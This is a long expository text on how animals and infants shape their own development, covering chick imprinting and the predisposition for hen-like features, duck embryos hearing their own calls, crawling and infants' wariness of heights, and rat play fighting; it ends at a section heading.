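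Newly hatched chicks approach almost anything conspicuous. After an hour or two with one object, a chick snuggles up to it and twitters, gives shrill calls when it disappears, and starts to avoid anything new. The object does not have to provide food or warmth. In a typical experiment, researchers hatch chicks in darkness, show each one an object when it is about a day old, and later let it choose between that object and another.

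### Lorenz's claim that imprinting is irreversible

Imprinting can be undone, although Konrad Lorenz argued in the 1930s that it could not. He also argued that it differed from other learning because it needed no reward and happened only within a short period. Bolhuis describes experiments from the 1960s in which Salzen and Meyer hung a coloured ball in each chick's cage for three days, and the chicks came to prefer that colour. After three more days with a ball of another colour, they preferred the new colour instead. Chicks that lived with one live hen and then another also switched their preference to the second hen.

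A weaker form of the claim has held up, because chicks do not forget the first object. When Cherfas and Scott repeated the experiment and then isolated the chicks for three days, the original preference came back. According to *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (2019), in later work with two very different objects, the first preference eventually returned whichever object the chicks had seen first, so an inborn liking for one of them cannot explain the return.

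The short period is also less strict than Lorenz thought. One early study found that ducklings had almost stopped responding to new objects by 30 hours after hatching, but other researchers got chicks to start following an object as late as ten days after. A chick that has imprinted on one object avoids others, so imprinting itself seems to end the period, though forced exposure can overcome the avoidance.

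How easily a preference reverses depends on what the chick saw first. In an experiment by Boakes and Panter, chicks spent two days with either a live hen or a moving toy windmill, then three days with a moving cup. Only the chicks that started with the windmill became attached to the cup.

### A preference for hens that needs no hen

In 1985 Mark Johnson, Gabriel Horn and Bolhuis trained day-old chicks with either a rotating red box or a rotating stuffed jungle fowl, a hen resembling the chicken's wild ancestor. A third group saw only white light. The researchers let each chick choose between the hen and the box, and measured its preference as the percentage of its approach activity directed at the hen. A score of 100 meant the chick tried to reach only the hen, and 50 meant it had no preference.

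All three groups favoured the hen more 24 hours after training than 2 hours after it, even the chicks that had trained on the box. The difference between trained and untrained chicks stayed about the same. If B(t) is the score of untrained chicks at time t, and L is the effect of training, a trained chick's score is

P(t) = B(t) + L.

To illustrate the pattern with invented figures, suppose that untrained chicks score 50 at first and 70 a day later, and that training on the box lowers the score by 30. Box-trained chicks would then score 20 at first and 40 a day later. They would still favour the box, but less strongly, even though their training had included no hen.

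Johnson and Horn explained such results with two separate processes. A predisposition gradually draws the chick towards things that look roughly like a hen, and a learning process stores the features of whatever object the chick spends time with. The predisposition affects which object a chick approaches, and so which one it is likely to learn about. It does not seem to restrict what the chick can remember, since chicks trained on the red box after the predisposition had developed could still learn the box's features.

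The predisposition needs some experience to develop, but the experience need not involve hens. Chicks kept in darkness developed it if they spent two one-hour periods in a running wheel at about a day old, but not if they spent no time in the wheel. The wheel worked only between about 20 and 40 hours after hatching, and its effect was present a day later but not two hours later. Running in the dark gives a chick no information about what a hen looks like, so it must allow the predisposition to develop rather than teach the chick what to prefer. Handling or exposure to light can also trigger the predisposition.

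To find out what the chicks were responding to, Johnson and Horn compared an intact stuffed hen with altered hens and other stuffed animals. Chicks preferred the intact hen to a box covered with small pieces of jungle fowl skin. But they did not prefer it to a hen with its wings, head, rump and legs reassembled in the wrong places, a head and neck alone, a stuffed duck, or even a stuffed polecat, which eats chicks. According to *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, later work narrowed the critical feature to the arrangement of the eyes and mouth.

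### Thirteen points of light

A real hen also moves. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato, 2005) separated her movement from her appearance by filming a walking hen and replacing her with 13 bright dots, most of them at her joints. People who watch the film see a walking animal at once, although any single frame looks like scattered dots.

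The researchers made several other films for comparison. In one, the dots from a single frame rotated together as a rigid object. In another, each dot wandered at random, at the same average speed as in the hen film. For a "scrambled hen", they shifted every dot one centimetre up, down, left or right but kept its original movement. They also filmed a walking cat.

The experiment used 765 chicks that had never seen anything. Each spent half an hour on a treadmill in the dark and then six minutes in a runway with a different film at each end. Every comparison used 95 or 100 chicks, and each chick took part only once. The chicks spent more time near the walking hen than near either the rigid or the random dots, and the same was true of the scrambled hen and the cat. They showed no preference for the walking hen over the scrambled hen or the cat.

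Vallortigara and colleagues propose that chicks respond to semi-rigid motion, in which some points keep a fixed distance from one another while others do not. An elbow and a wrist stay the same distance apart, for example, but a wrist and a knee do not. This describes walking vertebrates well but fits the scrambled hen less well. Take two dots one centimetre apart on a leg that swings forward from vertical by 30°. If scrambling moves the upper dot one centimetre backwards and the lower one a centimetre forwards, the distance between them changes during the swing from

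√(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2 cm to √(2.5² + 0.87²) ≈ 2.6 cm.

Scrambling the dots can destroy the fixed distances between them, yet the chicks still liked the result. They may have been responding partly to how each dot moved on its own.

Later experiments give some support to this simpler explanation. In *Born Knowing*, Vallortigara reports that chicks prefer an object that suddenly speeds up to one that moves steadily. The preference disappears if a screen hides the moment when the speed changes. Chicks also prefer an object that starts to move by itself to one that moves only after something bumps into it.

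The inborn specification can evidently be very crude. A face-like pattern, for instance, consists of three dark blobs inside an outline, two above and one below. Choosing the positions of three blobs on a grid of 100 squares takes

3 × log₂ 100 ≈ 20 bits.

The genome also has to build the circuits that detect the pattern and connect them to approach behaviour, but it does not need a detailed picture of a hen. Such a picture would be of limited use, because a chick has to follow its own mother, who looks different from the last generation's mothers, and it can learn what she looks like only from experience.

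Some evidence suggests that the specification may contain more than this. In *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024) gave 240 newly hatched chicks a choice between two point-light hens walking towards each other and two walking apart. Over half an hour, females spent slightly more time near the hens that faced each other, while males showed no preference. The effect was small, the difference between the sexes was barely significant (p = 0.047), and neither sex reliably approached the facing pair first. The result needs to be replicated before it can support much theory about inborn social knowledge.

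In *Evolutionary and Neural Bases of the Sense of Animacy*, Lorenzi and Vallortigara recount that human newborns also look longer at face-like patterns and at dots that move like an animal. Two findings count against the possibility that babies quickly learn the face preference from the faces they usually see within minutes of birth. Infant monkeys that had never seen a face preferred faces, including those of other species. And in Vallortigara's recordings of newborns' brain activity, the response to face-like patterns weakened over the first hours of life rather than strengthening.

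### Separate circuits for attraction and memory

The learning depends on a region of the chick's forebrain called the IMM (IMHV in older papers). Chicks with damage to this region on both sides do not learn to prefer the object they trained with, and damage soon after training severely weakens a preference they have already formed. In normal chicks, imprinting increases the binding of glutamate to a type of receptor involved in strengthening synapses. The increase was 59% in the left IMM, with no change in the right, and it was larger in chicks with stronger preferences.

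Damage to the IMM leaves the predisposition intact, so its circuits must lie elsewhere. Chicks with this damage still come to prefer a stuffed hen to a box, but after training with one of two stuffed hens, they cannot pick out the familiar one. Zanon and colleagues cite work by Elena Lorenzi and others, who found that animal-like motion activated the septal and preoptic areas, deep in the brain, in chicks with no visual experience. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the IMM because activation does not prove that the preference depends on these areas.

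Chicks will also work to see an imprinting object. They learn to step on a pedal that makes a conspicuous moving object appear, even if they have never seen it before, and chicks with a damaged IMM can still learn to do this. Seeing the object therefore rewards even a chick that cannot learn to prefer it to others. This suggests that the attraction to such objects is at least partly separate from the memory of a particular one.

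### How a chick collects views of its mother

A hen looks different from the front, the side and the back, so a chick needs several views to recognise her reliably, and its own behaviour helps it get them. Jackson and Bateson showed chicks a red or yellow flashing light, then let them press a pedal to change the colour. After 15 minutes with the first colour, chicks pressed the pedal to see the new one. After an hour, according to *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, they chose the familiar one. A brief preference for slight novelty could lead a chick to look at its mother from new angles before it finishes imprinting on her.

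The chick must also learn that these views belong to the same hen, and timing probably helps. Chicks that had seen two objects alternate, no more than 30 seconds apart, later found it harder to learn that only one of them led to food. They seemed to have grouped the two together. When a hen turns round, a chick sees her side and back in quick succession, whereas it usually sees different animals at different times.

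O'Reilly and Johnson (1994) built an artificial network that learns in a similar way. Its units stay active briefly after their input ends, and its connections follow a Hebbian rule. When an object moves across the simulated retina, the units that responded to its last position are still active when it reaches the next. The rule therefore connects both positions to the same units, and the network learns to recognise the object wherever it appears. Like the networks that learned from retinal waves, it relies on the fact that things seen close together in time usually belong together.

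It is less clear whether chicks learn more because they control what they see. In one experiment, exposure to an object did not help chicks later tell it from another if they had not approached it during training. The ducklings studied by Dyer and colleagues likewise had to follow the model hen before they came to prefer her. But an animal that does not approach may not be paying attention. Bolhuis and Johnson used a yoked control to separate these explanations. Some chicks made the object appear by their own actions, while others saw it at the same times without controlling it. The two groups formed equally strong preferences, so controlling the object did not help. Both groups formed stronger preferences than chicks that saw the object at regular intervals, so the irregular timing helped.

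### Duck embryos that hear themselves

A duckling's preference for its mother's call depends more clearly on data it generates itself, as Gottlieb's experiments with muted mallard embryos showed. *Development of the capacity to suffer in embryos and chicks* summarises a 1968 study by Gottlieb and colleagues, in which almost all duck embryos could produce several notes in a row by day 24 of incubation, a few days before hatching. Their calls already resembled the distress and contentment calls of hatched ducklings.

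*Experiential Canalization of Behavioral Development* (Gottlieb, 1991) explains that mallard ducklings respond to the rate of the notes in their mother's call, about four per second, while wood ducklings respond to a fall in pitch around 1,200 hertz. The embryos' own calls sound nothing like their mothers' to a human listener, but they contain the feature that each species responds to.

Gottlieb varied how much the embryos could hear before hatching. Twelve to 24 hours before hatching, embryos incubated together clapped their bills more when they heard a mallard mother's call, but not when they heard the calls of other species. Isolated embryos, which could hear only themselves, did not yet make this distinction, but they preferred the mallard call a day after hatching, so losing their siblings' calls had only delayed the preference. Embryos that were both isolated and muted also preferred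 the mallard call at first, but their preference became less specific, and after hatching they responded to the calls of some other species as much as to a mallard's.

*Developmental and dynamic systems* describes muting as eliminating the preference, but Gottlieb's own account is more precise. The embryo's calls are not what first makes the mother's call attractive. They keep the preference selective. Suppose that a duckling's response to a call of r notes per second is

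R(r) = e^(−(r − 4)²/2σ²),

where a smaller σ means sharper tuning. With a σ of 0.5, a call of three notes per second gets 14% of the response to a mallard's. With a σ of 2, it gets 88%. The widths are invented, but they illustrate how an animal could keep the same favourite rate and still lose most of its ability to choose.

To find out which features of the sound mattered, Gottlieb played recordings to muted embryos. The contentment call preserved the preference only when it was played at four notes per second and the embryos heard it before hatching. *Development of species identification in ducklings* (Gottlieb, 1982) reported that they also needed to hear the normal variation in the call. Hearing the call therefore has an instructive role, unlike running in a wheel. In a normal nest, an embryo can get this experience from its siblings as well as from itself.

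The embryo's calls also protect it from learning to prefer another species' maternal call. Ducklings that could hear themselves would learn a wood duck's call after hatching, but even after long exposure they liked it only as much as a mallard's. Muted embryos were more malleable. In 1987, Gottlieb had tested their acquired preference for a chicken's or wood duck's call only by playing those two calls against each other. In 1991 he added the mallard call and did not expect the acquired preference to survive, but the muted ducklings still preferred the foreign call to their own species' call.

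Gottlieb concluded that an animal's normal experience can steer its development towards the usual result and keep it there, a role that biologists had tended to give to genes alone. Inherited differences in the brain still matter. *When sounds come alive* describes how researchers transplanted developing neural tissue from quail embryos into chicken embryos, and the resulting chicks preferred quail calls. This is compatible with Gottlieb's results, because the genome can build a brain that both favours certain sounds and produces the calls that keep the preference sharp.

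### When a chick attaches itself to a box

Both processes can work normally and still produce a useless attachment. Chicks in laboratories have become attached to boxes, cylinders, balls and toy windmills, and Lorenz's greylag goslings followed people. Chicks even become attached to some artificial objects faster than to stuffed hens. But newly hatched curlews would not follow Lorenz, so some species are apparently born with much stricter criteria for what they will follow.

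The chick's looser preference does not distinguish a hen from a polecat, so it is safe only if a mother is close by and the first animals the chick sees are nearly always hens and other chicks. If these make up 95% of the animals it meets at close range, a preference for animals in general will lead it to a suitable companion 95% of the time. In an incubator with a polecat and no hen, the same preference would always lead it to the wrong companion.

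*Influences of Maternal Care on Chicken Welfare* reports that when a chick gives distress calls inside the egg, the hen calls back or moves onto the nest, and the chick falls silent or gives pleasure calls. After the chicks hatch, her clucks attract them and keep them together. Chicks learn a sound much better when they can see an object along with it, so they learn a hen's clucks more easily when they see her walking as she calls than when they only hear her.

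Siblings also matter, at least for the ducklings that Lickliter and Gottlieb trained with a stuffed mallard hen. Being with siblings helped these ducklings learn to prefer her, but being with chicks or Muscovy ducklings did not. Bolhuis cautions that the half-hour of training may have been too short, and that siblings might matter less with a live mother.

Chicks that first see an artificial object can still learn to prefer the motion of a living animal. Miura, Nishi and Matsushima (2020), in *Combined predisposed preferences for colour and biological motion make robust development*, showed chicks two films of moving dots at once. In one film the dots moved like a walking chicken, and in the other they moved in a straight line. When the walking dots were red and the other dots yellow, chicks learned to prefer the walking dots. When the colours were reversed, they formed no preference, probably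 because chicks are naturally attracted to red. But chicks that had first watched a rigidly moving artificial object did learn to prefer the yellow walking dots.

Seeing almost any moving thing, even a toy, may therefore strengthen a chick's preference for animal-like motion and direct its later learning towards a real animal. Miura and colleagues suggest that thyroid hormone is responsible, because imprinting raises its level in the forebrain and the hormone can make four- to eight-day-old chicks able to imprint again. The groups contained only about ten chicks each, and the chicks chose between films, so we don't yet know whether a chick attached to a toy would transfer its attachment to a live hen in this way.

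The correction also requires a hen to appear. A chick that sees only a box has nothing better to approach, however strong its predisposition. Even if the chick becomes attached to the box, that attachment may not determine its choice of mate. In an experiment by Vidal, male chicks that spent their first 15 days with an artificial object became strongly attached to it but showed no sexual preference for it at five months. Males that first met the object between days 31 and 45 did not form that early attachment, yet as adults they strongly preferred it as a sexual partner.

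## Crawling and the arrival of wariness of heights

Human infants usually start to crawl in the second half of their first year, and within weeks most avoid drops they would once have gone straight over. Joseph Campos of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues argue that infants acquire this wariness by moving around on their own. Many psychologists have assumed instead that it matures on a schedule, since falls can kill.

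### Moving and being carried

A crawling baby and a carried baby can travel through the same room and learn different things from it. A crawler usually looks where it is going, so the scene expands from a point ahead and streams backwards at the edges of its vision. This motion is optic flow, and retinal waves in mouse pups resemble it shortly before the pups' eyes open. A carried baby may face forwards, backwards or sideways, and often looks at nothing in particular, so the same forward movement can produce flow in almost any direction. The carried baby also issues no motor command to pair with the flow, and a forward model needs such pairs to learn.

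In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether it matters if an animal moves itself or is carried, using pairs of kittens raised in the dark. For three hours a day, one kitten walked around a lit enclosure while a mechanism attached to it carried the other through the same movements. The researchers then tested both on a visual cliff, a table with a clear, solid top. A patterned surface lies just under the top on the shallow side and far below it on the deep side. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, but those that had been carried showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

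The passenger was a yoked control, so differences in what the kittens saw cannot easily explain the result. But a passenger may also pay less attention. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues prevented kittens from walking but gave some toy cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups later distinguished the deep side from the shallow one, while kittens that had similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not. Kittens can evidently learn to see a drop without walking, and walking may help mainly by making them pay attention to what they see.

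Being carried might even do harm. In 1970 Hein and colleagues found that kittens that had been carried took longer to learn to stretch out a paw towards an approaching surface than kittens that had always walked. In another experiment, each kitten walked with only one eye open and was carried with only the other open. It later passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed with the second. A kitten that was timid or reluctant to move would have failed with both.

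These experiments concern how kittens use vision to guide their movements. They provide little evidence about fear, because a kitten that cannot tell where the drop is cannot show whether it is afraid of falling.

### Infants who see a drop but do not mind it

Human infants perceive depth two or three months before they become wary of heights, so the two can be studied separately. When researchers lower six-month-olds towards the shallow side of a visual cliff, the babies stretch out their arms to meet the surface. Over the deep side, they keep their arms in and land contentedly on their bellies. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Do Babies Learn to Be Wary of Heights?* describes young infants as seemingly enthralled by the drop. Their hearts slow down, as hearts tend to when something interests people. Months later, being lowered over the deep side makes their hearts speed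 up.

Studies have found little or no relation between how often infants have fallen and whether they avoid drops, so painful falls do not seem to explain the change. Babies who fall off a bed will often do it again, according to NSF's *No fear of falling*. Infants also do not seem to learn the wariness from their mothers' frightened faces, because they start using such expressions as a guide only after the wariness has appeared.

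Experience of moving predicts wariness of heights much better. In some studies, 60–80% of experienced crawlers avoided the deep side, compared with 30–50% of new crawlers. In 1992 Campos, Bennett Bertenthal and Rosanne Kermoian reported that infants of the same age were warier if they could crawl, and that time spent in a wheeled baby walker had a similar effect. They also followed an infant with an orthopaedic disability, who showed no wariness while unable to move about. These findings don't rule out that infants who move early are more advanced in other ways too.

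### How a drop could come to feel alarming

In 1990 Bertenthal and Campos had proposed a mechanism that depends on visual proprioception, the sense of one's own movement that comes from optic flow. Adults notice it when a train on the next track pulls away and they feel that their own train is moving. It also affects balance. In 1974 David Lee and Eric Aronson stood 13-month-olds in a small room whose walls could slide while the floor stayed still, and the babies swayed or fell over when the walls moved.

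On this account, a crawling infant first learns that flow at the edges of its vision accompanies its own movement. It has to watch where it is going and keep steady at the same time, so it comes to use the centre of its vision for steering and the edges for balance. It then combines the flow at the edges with signals from its inner ear, muscles and joints.

A drop removes much of the flow. If the head moves at speed v past a surface at distance d, at right angles to the line of sight, the surface appears to move at an angular speed of

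ω = v/d.

Suppose a crawling baby's head is 30 centimetres above the table and sways at 5 centimetres a second. The surface below streams past at 5/30 radians, or about 10 degrees, a second. On the deep side of a visual cliff, the pattern may be 120 centimetres lower, so the same sway produces only 5/150 radians, or about 2 degrees, a second. The signals from the baby's inner ear and muscles are unchanged, but the visual flow that normally accompanies them has fallen by four-fifths. A baby that relies on this flow for balance feels unsteady, which alarms it, while one that has never used it for balance is not made unsteady by the loss.

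The last step assumes that infants already dislike feeling unsteady. In 2008 Ichiro Uchiyama and colleagues found some support for this. Infants who had experience moving themselves adjusted their posture when the side walls of a moving room slid past, and showed negative emotions, even though there was no drop.

### The powered-cart experiment

*The Epigenesis of Wariness of Heights* (Dahl, Campos and colleagues, 2013) tested the mechanism in two studies. In the simpler one, 27 nine-month-olds who could crawl each sat in a moving room while the side walls slid back and forth. The researchers used force sensors under the legs of the seat to measure how closely each baby's swaying followed the walls. Later, each baby's mother called it across a visual cliff. Babies whose posture followed the walls more closely were more likely to avoid the deep side, but no more likely to avoid the shallow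 side, so they were not just reluctant to crawl to their mothers.

In the other study, researchers changed the infants' experience by randomly assigning seven-month-olds who could not yet crawl either to drive a small electric cart or to a control group. According to NSF, there were a dozen drivers. They pulled a joystick to move forward, and training lasted 15 days. The researchers then tested all the infants in the moving room. Because the infants could not crawl across a cliff, an experimenter held each one about a metre above it and lowered the baby towards each side. The researchers measured wariness by how much more the baby's heart sped up over the deep side than over the shallow one.

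The drivers scored higher than the controls on both tests. To find out whether the two effects were connected, Dahl and colleagues used a mediation analysis. In a standard form, X is 1 for a driver and 0 for a control infant, M is how strongly the infant responds to the moving walls, and Y is the difference in heart rate:

M = i₁ + aX + error

Y = i₂ + c′X + bM + error.

Here i₁ and i₂ are baselines, a is the effect of driving on balance, and b is how much heart rate changes with balance among infants who had the same experience. The part of driving's effect that passes through balance is a × b, and c′ is the rest. For example, if driving raised M by 2 points and each point went with 3 extra heartbeats a minute, the part passing through balance would be 6 beats a minute. In the actual data, drivers showed more wariness only to the extent that they also responded more strongly to the moving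 walls.

Random assignment makes this much better evidence than a comparison of crawlers with non-crawlers, and it shows that driving increased both responses. But the researchers did not randomly assign M, so b is still a correlation. A generally alert baby might respond strongly both to sliding walls and to being held over a drop. Among the control infants, too, those who responded more to the walls had a larger rise in heart rate over the deep side. This fits the mechanism, since some infants may learn to use flow without crawling, but differences in alertness could also explain it.

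Fear can also affect balance. *Effects of height-induced postural threat on static and dynamic balance performance* (2025), a meta-analysis, describes how being high up triggers fear-related changes in how people control their posture. This effect is unlikely to explain the infants' results, because the moving room had no drop for them to fear.

A more serious gap is that the control infants did not ride in carts steered by someone else, so they missed both riding in a cart and steering it. Held and Hein's results with kittens suggest that riding alone would not have been enough to produce wariness of heights, but Walk's suggest that it might have been if the ride was interesting.

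### Putting the flow back

If crawlers stop at an edge because they have lost optic flow, restoring it should make them more willing to cross. *Availability of Peripheral Optic Flow Influences Whether Infants Cross a Visual Cliff* reports a direct test of this with 62 infants aged nine and a half months. The researchers built a corridor along the length of a visual cliff and randomly assigned infants to walls with bold texture or little texture. Both kinds of wall were equally close, but the plainer ones produced hardly any visible flow. The more experienced crawlers were more likely to cross, and moved onto the deep side sooner, when the walls were boldly textured. Texture had no such effect on less experienced crawlers.

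Of the three experiments, only this one changed the flow at the drop itself, and the result is what Bertenthal and Campos would have predicted. It isn't conclusive, because patterned walls may also make a place look more enclosed and less dangerous. That would also matter most to experienced crawlers, since the others had less wariness to overcome.

### Does experience matter, or the age at which crawling starts?

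In 1981 John Richards and Nancy Rader reported nearly the opposite pattern. Infants who had started crawling early tended to cross the deep side, while those who had started late tended to avoid it. Length of experience did not predict avoidance. Richards and Rader suggested that a visual programme for guiding movement matures at a certain age. Infants who crawl before then would learn to rely on touch and keep trusting a surface that feels solid, while those who start later would rely on sight.

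The disagreement is hard to settle by observation because the variables are tied together:

age at test = age when crawling began + length of crawling experience.

If researchers test every infant at nine months, one who began crawling at six months has three months of experience and one who began at eight months has one. The early starters are therefore also the more experienced crawlers. Campos expects these infants to be more cautious, and Richards and Rader expect them to be less cautious. Testing infants at different ages helps, but no statistical adjustment can vary age at testing, age at crawling onset, or crawling experience while holding the other two constant.

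Later observations favour experience as the explanation. Campos, Bertenthal and Kermoian found that the length of infants' crawling experience predicted avoidance, regardless of the age at which they began crawling. In *Crawling Experience Predicts Avoidance of Real Cliffs and Water Cliffs*, Burnay and Cordovil (2016) tested 31 harnessed infants at a real drop, with no transparent surface that they could feel was solid. Infants with more crawling experience were again more likely to avoid the edge. The cart study avoids confounding experience with maturation because it randomly assigned which infants got the experience, and none of them had begun to crawl. It shows that some of the change can come early, but not that maturation is irrelevant.

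Some accounts still put more weight on maturation. *A framework for infants' emerging affect-cognition interface* (2026) describes the wariness that infants show at seven to nine months, especially towards strangers, as part of the continued maturation of withdrawal. An experiment on mice gives this view only limited support. In *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights* (2024), male mice that had never been on a raised platform moved differently and trembled more as its height increased, up to about 20 centimetres. In the dark, height made no difference. The mice were new to the platform but had spent their lives walking about, so the experiment does not show whether their fear needed that experience.

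### Fear, or knowledge of what the body can do

Karen Adolph of New York University accepts that experience matters but disputes what infants learn from it. *Fear of Heights in Infants?* argues that researchers have confused avoidance with fear, and that infants avoid a high drop because they perceive that they cannot get down it. An adult may likewise decline to jump a wide stream without being afraid of streams. According to The World's *Fear of heights seems pretty normal and even sensible* (2015), Adolph's research suggests that babies learn from ledges and narrow bridges without acquiring a phobia.

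Much of the evidence comes from infants who have just started to walk. Kari Kretch and Adolph used a real drop that they could adjust from 0 to 90 centimetres, with an experimenter ready to catch the baby. Twelve-month-olds who were experienced crawlers refused risky drops. Babies of the same age who had recently begun to walk stepped over the edge of the 90-centimetre drop on half the trials. Adolph suggests, in a release from the Society for Research in Child Development, that what looks like general knowledge in infants may be tightly linked to a particular motor skill.

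New walkers already have plenty of crawling experience. In *Decisions at the Brink*, Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016) tested ten new walkers. These infants had crawled for an average of three and a half months, almost as long as the crawlers in the study, but had walked for only about six weeks. They also tried to walk off impossibly high drops, and they followed their mothers' warnings inconsistently. If crawling had given them a general fear of heights, they should have kept it when they began to walk.

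A defender of the flow account could point out that standing changes the flow. A crawler whose head is 30 centimetres up loses three-quarters of the flow from the ground at a 90-centimetre drop. A walker whose head is 70 centimetres up has less flow to begin with and loses just over half of it. New walkers might therefore have to learn again how much flow to expect. This explanation keeps the mechanism but makes the wariness nearly as specific to a posture as Adolph says it is.

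Not every study finds that infants have to relearn to avoid drop-offs when they start walking. Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues (2021) followed infants from crawling to walking in *Experienced crawlers avoid real and water drop-offs, even when they are walking*. The infants avoided the drop-offs as experienced crawlers and behaved no differently as new walkers. Having already encountered the drop-offs while crawling may have helped them. In Adolph's experiments, adults coaxed infants with toys and snacks over repeated trials, and someone always caught them if they fell, so either procedure could have exaggerated its result.

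Adolph's group has also criticised the visual cliff. In a well-known experiment, no infant crossed a 30-centimetre cliff while its mother looked frightened. Karasik and colleagues note that 11 of the 17 infants in that condition did go over the edge before turning back, and would have fallen if the drop had been real. This criticism applies to studies that count crossings, but not to the cart study, which measured infants' heart rates as they were lowered. Those infants could not crawl, so they had not learned which drops they could crawl down, and such knowledge cannot explain why their hearts sped up. The faster heartbeat could, however, reflect arousal other than wariness.

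Height itself seems to matter little to infants on either view. In an experiment described in The Psychologist, Kretch and Adolph offered toddlers bridges of various widths, and the toddlers avoided narrow ones about equally whether the drop was short or long. They may not yet know that a longer fall hurts more, or may not apply that knowledge to themselves. Liu and colleagues (2022) found that one-year-olds expect other agents to minimise the danger of a fall, and infer which goal an agent prefers from how far it risks falling to reach each one. Ten-month-olds did not do so consistently.

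Campos told NSF that the wariness is less about heights than about "loss of balance". If so, infants may dislike losing their balance from the start and learn from their own movement that an edge can bring on that feeling. In that case, crawling would not create a new value. A lasting fear of heights could still develop from this, as people come to avoid high places even when their footing is secure, but none of these experiments followed infants long enough to observe it.

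Measuring feelings and choices together would help settle the dispute. Researchers could record the heart rates of new walkers at the edge of a real drop. A racing heart as a baby stepped off would show that it was alarmed but wrong about what its legs could do, while a calm response would show that it had kept no general fear from crawling. Even older children can feel threatened without moving more cautiously. *Impact of arm movement strategies on emotional state and gait outcomes* (2025) found that young adults took fewer steps a minute when walking at a height, while children did not, and suggests that children may be unable to turn a sense of threat into safer movement.

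A second experiment could separate the effect of optic flow from the effect of driving. Every infant would spend the same time in a cart, but some would drive between patterned walls, some would drive between plain walls, and some would ride between patterned walls while another baby steered. If Bertenthal and Campos are right, only the first group should become much warier when lowered over a drop. If attention matters instead, the passengers should also become much warier, provided the ride holds their attention.

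### Other changes that follow crawling

A 2000 review by Campos and colleagues linked crawling to a much wider set of changes. Parents of crawling infants reported that their babies showed more anger when thwarted and checked more often on where the parent was. Parents also behaved differently, because a baby who can reach a plug socket has to be told "no". These reports are correlational, and parents who have started to expect more of a baby may also describe the baby differently.

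There is better evidence that experience of moving about helps infants find hidden objects. In 1988 Kermoian and Campos tested 8.5-month-old infants by hiding a toy in one place and then in another. After a three-second delay, 76% of infants with at least nine weeks' experience of crawling on hands and knees or using a walker searched in the new place, compared with 13% of infants who could not move about. Infants who crawled on their bellies did no better than those who could not move about, perhaps because the effort left them little attention for their surroundings. In seven infants with spina bifida, a condition that delays crawling, successful searches on a simpler task rose from 14% before they could crawl to 64% afterwards.

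Bai and Bertenthal found a more specific effect. They hid an object under one of two cups and moved the infant to the other side of the table. Infants who crawled on hands and knees found the object 72% of the time, compared with 25% for infants who could not crawl. When the researchers turned the table instead, the groups did not differ. A general advantage in memory or maturity should have helped with both tasks, so crawlers seem to have learned specifically about the changes that their own movement produces.

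Rader has since run randomised experiments similar to the cart study. In *Effects on Attention in Pre-Crawling Infants Who Use a Robotic-Assisted Locomotor Device*, Rader, Boresta and Enav (2017) assigned five-month-olds to steer a robotic device or to a group that did not move. Two months later, the researchers measured how well the infants anticipated where to look when a task changed, and the results suggested an advantage for those who had steered. The evidence for social and emotional changes other than wariness still comes mostly from comparisons between infants who crawl and infants who do not.

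Long-term effects are even harder to establish. *Association between infant crawling characteristics and fundamental movement skill development* (2026) found that preschool children who had crawled too little as infants tended to have weaker movement skills, but cautioned that the link may not be causal. Children with motor impairments could provide better evidence. Gijbels and colleagues (2026) argue that giving these children powered mobility early may open up new ways to take part, learn and connect with others. Some of them would be moving by themselves for the first time well after the usual age, so it would be hard to attribute any change that soon followed to age alone.

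## Rough-and-tumble play and the social brain

Many young mammals spend a good part of the day wrestling with one another once they can move around on their own. In this play fighting, also called rough-and-tumble play, each partner tries to gain an advantage but holds back enough to keep the contest going. Each animal partly generates its own experience, because its attacks provoke its partner's counterattacks. Most of what biologists know about the effects of play fighting comes from laboratory rats, and much of that from Sergio Pellis's group at the University of Lethbridge.

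### How play differs from fighting

A playing rat tries to nuzzle the nape of its partner's neck. In a serious fight, the attacker bites the other rat's flanks and rump. Pellis, Pellis and colleagues (2022), in *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior*, point out that an observer can see when play turns into aggression because the attacker changes its target. Posture is a less reliable guide. Play fights often lead to a pin, in which one rat lies on its back and the other stands over it, but *Crying With Laughter* notes that pins are also common in serious fights between adult males.

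Playing rats also take turns. In about 30% of juvenile play fights, the defender counterattacks successfully and the original attacker has to defend itself. The rat on top helps cause these reversals. It usually steadies itself by keeping its hind feet on the ground, but juveniles more often stand on their squirming partner with all four feet. *The Function of Play in the Development of the Social Brain* (Pellis, Pellis and Bell, 2010) reports that counterattacks are much more likely to succeed against a rat in this unstable position.

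Rats start to play at about 17 days of age and take about another ten days to develop their full set of tactics. Play is most frequent between days 30 and 40, declines at puberty and continues at a lower level in adults. These changes in frequency reflect how often rats attack, since at every age they defend themselves against at least 80% of attacks. Very young rats mostly defend themselves standing up, while juveniles mostly roll onto their backs, although standing works better. Males go back to standing at puberty, but a subordinate male still rolls over when he plays with a dominant one.

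### A drive from below the cortex

Rats do not need a cortex to play. When researchers removed the whole cortex from newborn rats, the animals still used all the normal tactics of attack and defence, and the amount they played rose and fell with age as usual. But they did not switch to rolling over as juveniles, and the way they stood on a partner did not change with age.

More limited damage shows what each part of the cortex contributes. Damage to the motor cortex prevents the juvenile change in defence. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, no longer adjust their play to each partner. Damage to the neighbouring medial prefrontal cortex makes it harder for a rat to coordinate complex movements with a partner's.

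The drive to play seems to depend on deeper brain structures, including the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain. Science News' *Playful behavior in rats is controlled by a specific area* describes an experiment in which blocking activity in certain cells there made rats play much less and respond less to tickling.

The juvenile changes that depend on the cortex are odd if the aim of play is to win. Rolling over gives up the initiative, and standing on a moving partner makes a rat easier to topple. Both make the outcome less certain. If the roles reverse in a fraction p of play fights, the uncertainty about whether a given fight will include a reversal is

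H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

At 30%, H is 0.88 bits. If rats held on to every advantage and the figure fell to 5%, H would be 0.29 bits.

### Training for the unexpected

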